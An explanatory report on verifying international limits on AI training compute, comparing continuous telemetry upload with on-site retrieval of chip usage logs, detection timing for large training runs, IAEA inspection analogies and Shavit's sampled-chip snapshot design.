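# Continuous telemetry upload versus on-site retrieval of AI chip usage logs

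## What chip usage logs are and the two ways to collect them

A chip usage log records what an AI chip did and when. It may include the hours the chip was active, the operations it performed, the power it drew, or a fingerprint of its memory contents. Researchers who study AI governance have proposed using such logs to check compliance with rules on very large AI systems, such as a cap on the computing used to train one model. It is hard to tell from outside a data center whether it is obeying such a cap.

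For the log to be useful, someone outside has to obtain it, and there are two basic ways to do this. Under continuous upload, machines in the data center automatically send records out over a network, at intervals from seconds to days. Under on-site retrieval, the records stay in the building until an inspector comes and either copies them there or takes away the chip or disk that holds them.

The chips are AI accelerators, processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Training a model means using a large amount of data to adjust its internal numbers, called weights. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts computing as large-scale when it takes thousands of these chips for several months.

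The vendor designs and sells the chip. Many chips pass through server builders, distributors and resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*), so the vendor may have no direct contact with the final buyer. The operator runs the data center, sometimes for its own models and sometimes as a cloud company that rents computing to others. The verifier checks the operator's compliance. It could be a regulator such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, or it could be another state, an international body or an accredited auditor.

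### What a log can contain

The easiest records to collect come from counters that already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that an H100 counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, as well as instructions, memory accesses, and traffic on its links to other chips. It also measures power. Engineers put the counters there for debugging, and firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, gives access to them. Ansari therefore rates them the weakest basis for a log when the operator wants to cheat.

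The number of operations can be estimated instead of counted directly. Avellar and Grunewald multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilization (the share of that peak it reaches), the seconds it was active and the number of chips. One chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for an hour, performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Power readings have the advantage that the sensor can sit outside the machine. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a cable, to record 23.4 hours of GPU activity. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and inference). The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. However, the method needs a good recording of the permitted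 work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording used to fit the model, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of legitimate idle time. That failure is obvious, but corrupt recordings can also undermine the check.

Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines, give a much richer record but produce too much data to store in full. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or process the data on the spot. A log can also consist of fingerprints of chip memory taken at intervals, as in Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design, in which inspectors collect logs from a sample of chips. Alternatively, firmware can reduce an hour of counter readings to a signed summary a few lines long.

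### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and the hash does not reveal the file's contents, so an operator can share the hash of a model's weights without sharing the weights. Anyone who later has access to a file can compute its hash and compare the two to check whether it is the same file.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check. If a chip signs a record with a key that the operator cannot read, the operator cannot edit the record without invalidating the signature. The signature does not ensure that the original reading was correct.

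Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. Because the firmware writes the log, the verifier compares the firmware's hash with that of an approved version. One check gives little evidence of what the chip runs during the rest of the day, so Baker and colleagues suggest additions such as an irreversible counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

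### One record on each route

Suppose a rule requires one record per chip per hour. Nobody runs the whole chain that follows; its parts come from published designs.

Both collection methods start the same way. At the end of the hour, the firmware reads the counters and records 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the start and end times, the chip's identity and a sequence number, such as 8,412. It then signs the entry and stores it on the chip or on a disk in the server.

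For an upload, the server then sends the entry through the operator's network. The recipient checks the signature, checks that entry 8,412 follows entry 8,411, and returns an acknowledgment. In a lenient design, the acknowledgment only allows the server to delete its copy. Baker and colleagues also describe a strict version, in which a chip loses some of its functions if the acknowledgment doesn't arrive within an expected time. With uploads, the recipient can quickly notice a missing record but can't tell a broken cable from a deliberate cut.

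Without an upload, entry 8,412 stays on the disk, and each chip adds 8,760 entries a year, one per hour. An inspector eventually visits, copies the entries, and has to establish that none are missing. In one method Baker and colleagues describe, the chip keeps a count of its records in secure storage. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the count together with that number, which stops the operator from replaying an old answer. If the count is 8,760 and the disk holds 8,700 entries, sixty hours of records are missing, and the inspector learns this only on the day of the visit.

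Published plans include on-site visits more often than on-chip verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development by international agreement. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include verification mechanisms built into the chip.

Whether the logs are uploaded or collected on site, the verifier compares them with the operator's declaration, a confidential statement of which jobs ran on the machines. A single entry covers too little of a large training run to settle whether the declaration is accurate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or almost seven million entries at 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe this comparison as compute accounting. The data center keeps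 a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms it, perhaps by re-running parts of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If the totals do not match, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, and only in extreme cases demand that the chips be switched off in the meantime.

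The totals also depend on knowing how many chips there are. Complete, accurate logs from 9,000 declared chips would not reveal another 1,000 in an undeclared building, whether the logs are uploaded continuously or retrieved on site.

### Who receives an upload

Writers often use "upload" for three different arrangements. In the most ordinary one, the data go to the operator's own dashboard. Ansari notes that cloud companies already collect chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. Those figures don't have to leave the company.

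The data can also go to the vendor, which knows the hardware and could use the records for maintenance and support. However, a vendor has no general duty to pass them to a regulator, and the operator is its customer. The distinction between sending data to a dashboard and sending it to a vendor can be unclear, because vendors also make monitoring tools for operators. One example is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes as a tool for customers to monitor chips across data centers.

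A verifier can use the records to check compliance only after receiving them. Avellar and Grunewald propose something close to this for cloud companies, which would add up the FLOP each customer used and submit the totals to BIS or to accredited auditors. The company under scrutiny would compile the reports and send them over a network. Because it would do this only twice a year, an inspector who visited monthly would get more recent information.

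Store-and-forward lies between the two routes. The site keeps the full records and sends them, or a summary, when a link is available. The summary can consist only of hashes. In one scheme from Baker and colleagues, the operator supplies hashes of its data, the verifier picks some of them blindly, and the operator has to store the matching data for later analysis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a related idea to network traffic. The verifier hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the data center, and the operator must later show, on request, that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Early hashes make it hard to rewrite the record before an inspection. They leak very little, but the verifier can't learn much from them until someone examines the underlying data.

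### What the law requires now

None of the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires usage logs for AI chips. All three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found in April 2026 that none had an independent technical means of checking them. The closest US requirement is a BIS rule that data centers with Validated End User status keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These records show what equipment the data centers hold, but not what it computed.

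The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would not change this. In November 2026 it was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America. The committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for ways to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which is a matter of location. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft postponed telemetry until after a feasibility study.

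Purpose-built on-chip metering is also still at the research stage, according to Ansari, who cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

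### Six questions for any arrangement

Reporting latency is the time between an event on the chip and the moment the verifier can act on a record of it. It includes the time until someone has read the log, so a record that arrives in a second but waits a month for an analyst has a latency of a month.

How much a usage log exposes depends on what it records. An hourly operation count shows when a company is busy, while tapped traffic could contain model weights or customers' prompts. A permanent connection also gives an intruder something to attack. Baker and colleagues point out that keeping monitoring devices off the internet reassures the operator, because the devices cannot easily send secrets out and the verifier cannot easily send a sabotage command to many of them at once.

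The amount of data to send or store varies enormously. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security hardware attached to AI chips, estimates the size of a FLOP log covering a million separate sources at roughly 30 megabytes, which is easy to send anywhere. Raw traffic from a network tap is far larger.

Air-gapped facilities have no network connection to the outside world, so they cannot upload logs live. Some remote firmware checks may also be impossible there, since Baker and colleagues warn that attestation queries at random times may be incompatible with an air gap.

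Several parties can stop log collection. An operator can disconnect a cable, a vendor can end a service, and a government can refuse an inspector entry at the border. The verifier then has to decide what the missing logs mean.

Finally, a signed log is only as trustworthy as the key and firmware behind the signature, and hardware security has a poor history. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Physical access lets an inspector look for tampering, but collecting a log in person does not correct false entries. Some researchers therefore look for evidence that does not depend on the chip's own reporting. Kimpson's coil is one attempt. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which runs computing tasks on the GPU and uses their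 timing and memory behavior as statistical signs of how heavily the GPU is in use. This method does not rely on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters.

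## How quickly reports must arrive to catch one large training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an operator with 100,000 chips secretly starts a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. To interrupt it, the verifier must receive a record of the run and act on it before the run ends. The time available depends on the size of the run and the speed of the cluster.

This example assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that contribute to the training. That is two and a half times the rate in the earlier example of an hourly record, because the chip here is newer. The 100,000 chips perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 8.64×10²⁴ per day, so the run takes about 58 days. A million chips would finish it in 5.8 days.

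### Four schedules for the same run

The table shows when the verifier could first see a record of the run. The entries for scheduled visits show the worst case, in which the operator starts the run just after an inspector leaves.

| Collection schedule | 100,000 chips (58 days) | 1,000,000 chips (5.8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly upload | After 0.07% of the run | After 0.7% of the run |
| Visit every 30 days | Day 30, with 52% of the run complete | 24 days after the run ends |
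| Visit every 90 days | 32 days after the run ends | 84 days after the run ends |
| Unannounced visits, one per 90 days on average | 47% chance of a visit during the run | 6% chance of a visit during the run |

Monthly visits, which match the 30-day detection target in Shavit's 2023 design, leave the verifier 28 days to stop the run on the smaller cluster. By then the run has used 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the limit. Even weekly visits can fail to stop a run on the larger cluster, because it can start and finish between two visits.

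If the unannounced visits come at random and independently of one another, the chance that no inspector arrives in t days is e^(−t/90). The chance of at least one visit during the run is therefore 1 − e^(−58/90), or about 47%. The chance of a visit in the first half of the run is a little over a quarter.

Regular quarterly visits would do better than random ones against an operator who started at a random moment, since 58 of every 90 possible starting days (64%) lead to a visit during the run. But an operator who knows the schedule can start the day after a visit and reduce that chance to zero. Random visits remove this option because the date of the last visit doesn't help the operator predict the next one.

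More frequent visits raise the odds quickly at first. A 90% chance of a visit during the 58-day run requires one every 25 days on average, or 14 to 15 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, counts 90% as a high probability of detection in its inspection criteria and 50% as a medium one (IAEA, 2014). For the million-chip run, a 90% chance would require a visit every two and a half days, which is close to stationing an inspector at the data center permanently.

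### When analysis takes longer than collection

These figures assume that the verifier understands the logs at once, but analysis will take time. Reporting latency has four parts: the logging interval, the transmission time or the wait for a visit, the analysis, and the official response. No verifier of training limits exists yet, so any figures for analysis and response are guesses. Suppose analysis takes 14 days and a government then needs 7 more days to order the chips switched off.

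With hourly records and immediate upload, the order comes on day 21, when the run is 36% complete. With monthly visits, it can come as late as day 51, when the run is 88% complete. Immediate upload therefore saves up to a month, but weekly visits would save most of that time, with the order coming by day 28. Replacing daily uploads with hourly ones would save less than a day.

Analysis becomes the bottleneck when analysis and response take up most of the available time. A verifier that wants to stop the 58-day run by its halfway point has 29 days. Analysis and response take 21 of them, which leaves eight for collection. If they took all 29, no collection method would be fast enough. On a million chips, the run reaches its halfway point in less than three days, so the same 21 days of analysis and response would finish 15 days after the run ended.

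A computer can add up the records quickly, although 100,000 chips produce 2.4 million hourly records a day. Checking the totals against the operator's declaration and resolving any discrepancies takes longer. Staff may also be scarce. Avellar and Grunewald judge that BIS would lack resources even with the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for 2027. They propose giving much of the checking to companies and accredited auditors, and using language models to review documents. Their subject is export controls, but a limit on training would create the same kind of work.

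Checking the logs more often also produces more false alarms. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 5% as the usual ceiling for the chance that a statistical test signals missing nuclear material when none is missing. At that rate, a verifier who tested a data center's logs once a month would expect one false alarm every 20 months, while hourly tests would produce about 70 during the 58-day run. The verifier could set a stricter threshold or combine several days of data before each test, but combining data would lose some of the time saved by continuous upload. The verifier could also let the chips shut down automatically after an alarm, without waiting for an official decision, but each false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work on 100,000 chips.

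The wording of the rule can matter more than the speed of the connection. If the treaty only sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run breaks no rule until it passes that total on day 12. Even with immediate upload, analysis that starts that day leads to an order on about day 33, when 56% of the run is complete. If operators must also declare large jobs in advance, an undeclared job is a violation from its first hour, so analysis can start nearly 12 days earlier.

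### Stopping a run and proving it happened

A quarterly visit comes too late to stop the 58-day run, but the inspector can still discover it from the logs on the disk. If those logs are complete and genuine, they show on day 90 what the chips did on day 10. For discovering a past run, protecting the logs from deletion and alteration matters much more than whether they are uploaded or collected on site.

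Proof that arrives after the training run has finished can be enough to deter an operator with something to lose. A cloud company that depends on export licenses might not risk them for one forbidden model, even if the verifier would take three months to notice. Proof also gives other governments grounds to retaliate. Late proof is a weaker deterrent against an operator who wants the model badly enough to accept the penalty, because the model will already exist by then.

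If a report arrives after a training run has ended, there may already be many copies of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive and takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. An inspector who proves on day 90 that a run ended on day 58 has to consider 32 days in which copies could have left the building. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing plutonium by measuring what remains, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so a later inventory would not reveal it.

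Stopping a run early may only delay it. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to start again. An operator whose machines are shut down on day 30 could move the latest checkpoint to another cluster of the same size and finish in 28 more days. To prevent this, the verifier would also have to secure the checkpoints or be able to monitor the other cluster.

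The two collection methods suit different aims. For a run of two or three months, on-site visits can establish what happened and deter operators who fear the consequences. Preventing the model from being completed requires frequent collection and a verifier who can reach a decision within days or weeks. For a run of less than a week, continuous upload would help only if the verifier had made much of that decision in advance.

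### How long frontier runs take

The 58-day run is somewhat shorter than the largest runs with published estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, lists six runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with known durations. All six lasted between 89 and 104 days:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 95 |
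| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 2024 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 2024 | 1.8×10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 3.5×10²⁶ | 90 |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computing as GPT-4 in slightly less time because its developer had a faster cluster. A 90-day run would probably overlap with a quarterly visit, and monthly visits would give the verifier at least two chances to intervene. But these data cover only a few companies, none of which was trying to avoid an inspector, and include no models from 2026.

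Older training runs of similar size took very different amounts of time. DeepMind trained AlphaCode, a system for writing programs, in about six days with 2.4×10²³ FLOP. Amazon's AlexaTM language model used slightly less compute but took 120 days. An operator with enough chips can therefore choose a short run, and a run under a fixed compute limit takes less time as clusters grow.

Epoch AI estimates from an analysis of 38 large language models that the length of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027.

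The argument for a limit on the length of a training run is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If the run must finish by a fixed time T, though, a later start also leaves less time for training. If efficiency grows exponentially at a rate g per year, a run that starts at time S produces a result proportional to (T − S) × e^(gS), which is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch estimates that each year chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient. Then g = ln(1.35) + ln(3), or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With the uncertainty in these rates included, Epoch's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

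One objection is that developers don't plan this way. New chips arrive in jumps, often a year or more apart, so a delay of a few months may bring no improvement. A company that buys chips for one run can also use them afterward, so buying early costs it less. Developers also worry about releasing a model after their competitors, which the calculation leaves out. Epoch acknowledges that progress comes in steps but doesn't expect this to change its conclusion much, and says developers can add new chips to a run already under way.

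The objection undermines the formula as a description of how companies choose a run's length. It is a weaker objection to a rough maximum, because the rush to release a model pushes developers toward shorter runs, though OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days. But a verifier mainly needs to know how short a run can be, and the economic argument gives no minimum. Epoch expects that developers who stop lengthening their runs could add chips more quickly or spread training across several clusters. Adding chips gives an inspector less time to catch a run of a given size. Spreading the work across clusters makes each building's logs look less suspicious unless the verifier combines them.

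Another difficulty with focusing on single runs is that they account for a small part of the computing used to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research computing. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over slightly later periods, they made up 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

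These figures are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the operations performed is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more failed jobs and waiting. The estimates are also uncertain, and MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2% if its video models are left out of the final runs. Even so, all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final runs.

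The verifier therefore has to pick out a large run from a great deal of other heavy use. The 58-day example takes 139 million chip-hours. If that were a tenth of the developer's research computing, the verifier would have another 1.25 billion chip-hours in the logs to explain. A limit on single runs would also leave most of the computing behind a new model unregulated. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier might reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Such a company could need less computing for experiments, and so leave a smaller record of its preparations.

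### Intervals in existing rules

Nuclear inspectors have a long-established way to decide how often to check. In Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, the stated objective of the IAEA's comprehensive agreements is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For timeliness, the IAEA's criteria set three goals:

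- One month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
- Three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel.
- One year for indirect-use material, such as natural or low-enriched uranium.

The goals are based on conversion time, the time needed to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives estimates of one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and similar unirradiated materials, one to three months for material in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. According to the 2001 edition, detection time should roughly match conversion time, although the IAEA may accept longer goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

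The IAEA's timeliness goals don't exactly match conversion times. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal takes only seven to ten days to convert into finished parts, but the goal for detecting its diversion is one month. A state that diverted the metal just after an inspection could have finished parts about three weeks before that deadline. The IAEA has also missed its goals at some facilities. In 2000 it fully met the timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85% of facilities, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank.

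The IAEA still uses the one-month goal. According to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency cited the goal in July 2025, about six weeks after military attacks had halted inspections, when it told Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

A verifier of AI training could likewise set the interval by how long a site would need to complete a forbidden run. A data center with 10,000 of the chips in the example would need 19 months for the full 5×10²⁶ FLOP and almost four months to reach the treaty's limit, so quarterly visits might be adequate. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 12 days. These times would shrink as operators installed more and faster chips, whereas nuclear conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries. A treaty that fixed the interval in days would therefore soon be out of date.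 It would be safer to tie the interval to a site's total computing power, and to treat sites that can train one model together as a single site.

The European Union sets a shorter deadline, but it applies to a declaration by the developer. Article 52 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the provider of a general-purpose model at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The 100,000-chip cluster passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours, so a notification two weeks later would arrive on day 15, when the run is 26% complete. On a million chips, it would arrive eight days after the run ends. However, a company that reserves a cluster for a run of this size knows beforehand that it will pass the threshold, so the two weeks should normally begin before training does,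 though the deadline works only if the company is honest about its plans.

US export rules have allowed reports to arrive much later. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Validated End User status for data centers, which lets approved foreign sites receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. Under BIS regulations as of May 2026, these data centers had to report by July 15 on the first half of the year and by January 15 on the second. If the 58-day run began on January 1, it would end on February 27, and the next report would be due 138 days later. The report would list the chips in stock, the dates they arrived, and in some cases the data center's customers, but it would include nothing about the run. BIS could also ask to review those records on site.

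The reporting rules may have changed since then. The original 2024 version also required a description of the data center's current compute, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In January 2025 the Biden administration revised the program as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of limits on chip exports. The law firm Pillsbury noted in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although BIS had stopped enforcing it, and that rescinding it could restore the earlier regulations. BIS rescinded the rule that November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

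## An early design in which inspectors collect logs from sampled chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) presented the first full design for on-site retrieval. Shavit wanted a verifier to learn of any forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. The design assumes that an operator would break the rule only if it could still appear compliant, so a high chance of discovery, even after the run ends, should deter it. A verifier who wants to catch a run before it finishes can set a lower threshold and check chips on a rolling basis.

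Nobody has built the whole system, and Shavit presented it as a set of technical problems to solve. Later proposals reuse parts of it. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe partially re-running declared jobs.

### What the chip records

A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Training updates the shards at every step, so at any moment a chip holds a partial result of the run in progress.

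In Shavit's design, the firmware briefly freezes each chip at random moments. The chip copies its shard to the server's main processor, which saves this snapshot to storage the operator controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard and puts it where the operator can't reach it. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

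Shavit's estimates are based on an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, about 95% of the chips hold at least one snapshot's hash after 30 days of training. Taking one snapshot per chip every hundred days would interrupt the work less, but only 26% of the chips would hold a hash after 30 days, and inspectors would have to check nearly four times as many chips.

Freezing one chip may force all the chips training the same model to wait, because they work in step. At Shavit's rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips takes 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. If each snapshot took a tenth of a second, the cluster would lose 1.2% of its time, and at one second each it would lose 12%. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one. The verifier could take snapshots less often for very large runs, because they leave evidence on many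 chips.

### Where the hash goes

Shavit proposes two places to store the hash. The firmware can store it on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits a data center without an outside connection. Or the chip can sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and then wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. The operator keeps the full snapshot in both cases, so the upload is tiny and reveals almost nothing about the model.

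A broken network link doesn't affect computing if the hash stays on the chip, but if the chip has to upload it, the data center needs a working link to keep training. The rule as written allows no grace period. After a link failed, a chip working alone could continue for ten days on average before its next snapshot stopped it. A run on 100,000 chips would stop within seconds, because one chip would soon reach a snapshot and the rest would have to wait for it.

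An operator therefore gains nothing by cutting the cable. But whoever controls the server can halt training by withholding acknowledgments, and so can an outsider who blocks the connection. A company might accept this from its own regulator, but a government is unlikely to give a rival such power over its data centers. As a compromise, chips could store unsent hashes and keep working for a day or two, which would make the system a form of store-and-forward.

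Uploading a hash preserves it if the chip disappears. If hashes exist only on the chips, an operator could destroy the evidence by destroying the hardware. To address this, Shavit proposes that the verifier should investigate whenever an operator reports losing a large number of chips.

### Matching a hash to a training run

An inspector can learn little from a hash alone, so the operator has to supply the matching snapshot and show which training run produced it. To do this, the operator keeps a training transcript containing the run's settings and random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints of the weights. These almost completely determine the resulting weights, so Shavit considers it plausible that fitting a false transcript to a real snapshot would be very hard.

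The operator regularly sends the verifier the hashes logged by all of its chips, along with hashes of the matching transcripts. The verifier then chooses a sample of chips for inspectors to examine and compares the hashes stored on them with those the operator reported. To conceal a forbidden run, the operator would have to leave out the hashes from every chip involved and hope that the verifier chose none of those chips.

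The verifier also has to check that the transcripts are genuine. For this, Shavit adapts a method called proof of learning. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and checks that the result is close to the later checkpoint. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware differences would make the results diverge.

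This test runs on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no network connection or permanent storage. The operator supplies the data, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes the operator submitted earlier. It then runs the test and reports only whether the operator passed, so the verifier never sees the data or the weights.

The design's main weakness is that the operator could forge a training transcript. By 2023 researchers had found ways to fool proof-of-learning tests, and forgery is harder to prevent in Shavit's setting because the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training run.

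Shavit suggests several defenses. The firmware could log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the operator cannot yet know what weights will result, but it is unclear how to do this for online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces some of its training data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know what to prepare for.

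### Why an inspector has to see the chip

A verifier needs to inspect chips only if it cannot rely on them to report their own logs accurately. Shavit thinks remote reports backed by attestation may be enough to deter most operators, but not a determined and well-funded one such as a state. An owner has unlimited physical access to its chips and can use it to undermine both the attestation and the mechanism that allows only signed firmware to run. The chips could then send false reports with valid signatures, which a remote verifier could not distinguish from true ones.

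Physical inspection helps because most of these attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Tamper-evident packaging would make the attacks even harder to hide. Later research confirmed that physical access can defeat the security features of commercial hardware. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state.

Tampering may not always leave marks. Shavit also wants chips to resist side-channel attacks, which extract secret keys from signals such as a chip's power use or timing, and some of these attacks cause no damage. An operator with a stolen key could sign false hashes on another machine and upload them, and an inspector would find the chip intact. If the chip also stored a copy of each hash, the inspector could notice that the uploaded hashes were different. A hidden backdoor in the vendor's signed firmware would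 leave no physical marks either, and Shavit acknowledges that a verifier may have to consider collusion between vendor and operator.

The inspector first checks the serial number, which vendors often burn into the chip. A match shows that this is the chip the verifier chose and that the operator has not secretly sold it. A printed label is weaker evidence, and Avellar and Grunewald advise export inspectors to check serial-number stickers for tampering. The inspector then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

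The inspector can visit the data center, or the operator can ship the chosen chips to a neutral site. A visit may be cheaper when one building holds several of the chips. Shipping suits an operator that does not want inspectors inside its data center. Technicians can usually remove the servers easily, and the operator can take out sensitive storage before shipping them. The inspector can still read the hashes if they are stored in the chip's own memory.

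Shipping would cause little disruption. Suppose a data center with 100,000 chips has 771 checks a year, a figure from Shavit's estimates, and each check removes an eight-chip server for a week. The data center would lose about 0.12% of its chip time.

A neutral site has other drawbacks. The inspector cannot search the data center for undeclared chips, and the operator has time alone with each chip after learning that the verifier has chosen it. The operator could not easily repair physical damage in that time, but it might install the approved firmware just before shipping the chip. Shavit therefore suggests that chips attest remotely, well before an inspection, that they have the right firmware, so even on-site retrieval may depend on some remote reporting.

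### How many chips inspectors would check

Shavit estimated how many checks would give a 90% chance of discovering a run within 30 days of its end. In the table, Shavit assumed H100 chips that save a snapshot every ten days on average.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1×10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6×10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
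| About 10²⁵ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they occupy more chips. An operator could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year on only 314 H100s. If the operator owned 100,000 H100s, about one check in 330 would find a chip with evidence of the run, and 771 checks would have a 10% chance of finding none. By Shavit's calculation, using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the verifier gets more opportunities to check each chip.

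These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there, so the verifier needs enough snapshots from after that point. Several operators could also each contribute a few chips to one run, and to catch them the verifier would have to sample from all their chips together.

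In the earlier example of a 58-day run, the operator uses all 100,000 of its chips and passes the limit on day 12. An inspector who checked one chip after the run would have a 99% chance of finding a snapshot taken after the run passed the limit. Inspectors need the hundreds of checks to find a run hidden among many chips doing legitimate work.

Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, or about four per working day, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The 232 inspectors do not include the staff who would check transcripts or run the trusted clusters.

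The world now has more chips than Shavit assumed, but they are slower on average. Epoch AI reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the fourth quarter of 2025. It separately estimates that the computing power sold by then was about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Shavit's assumption amounts to 30 million H100 equivalents. The number of checks depends on total computing power if inspectors choose faster chips proportionally more often.

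The next table applies Shavit's method to newer figures. The 2026 estimate assumes the stock grew 2.6-fold that year, the latest annual growth in computing capacity reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Inspectors for 10²⁵ FLOP runs | Inspectors for 10²⁶ FLOP runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 232 | 23 |
| 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | about 155 | 15 |
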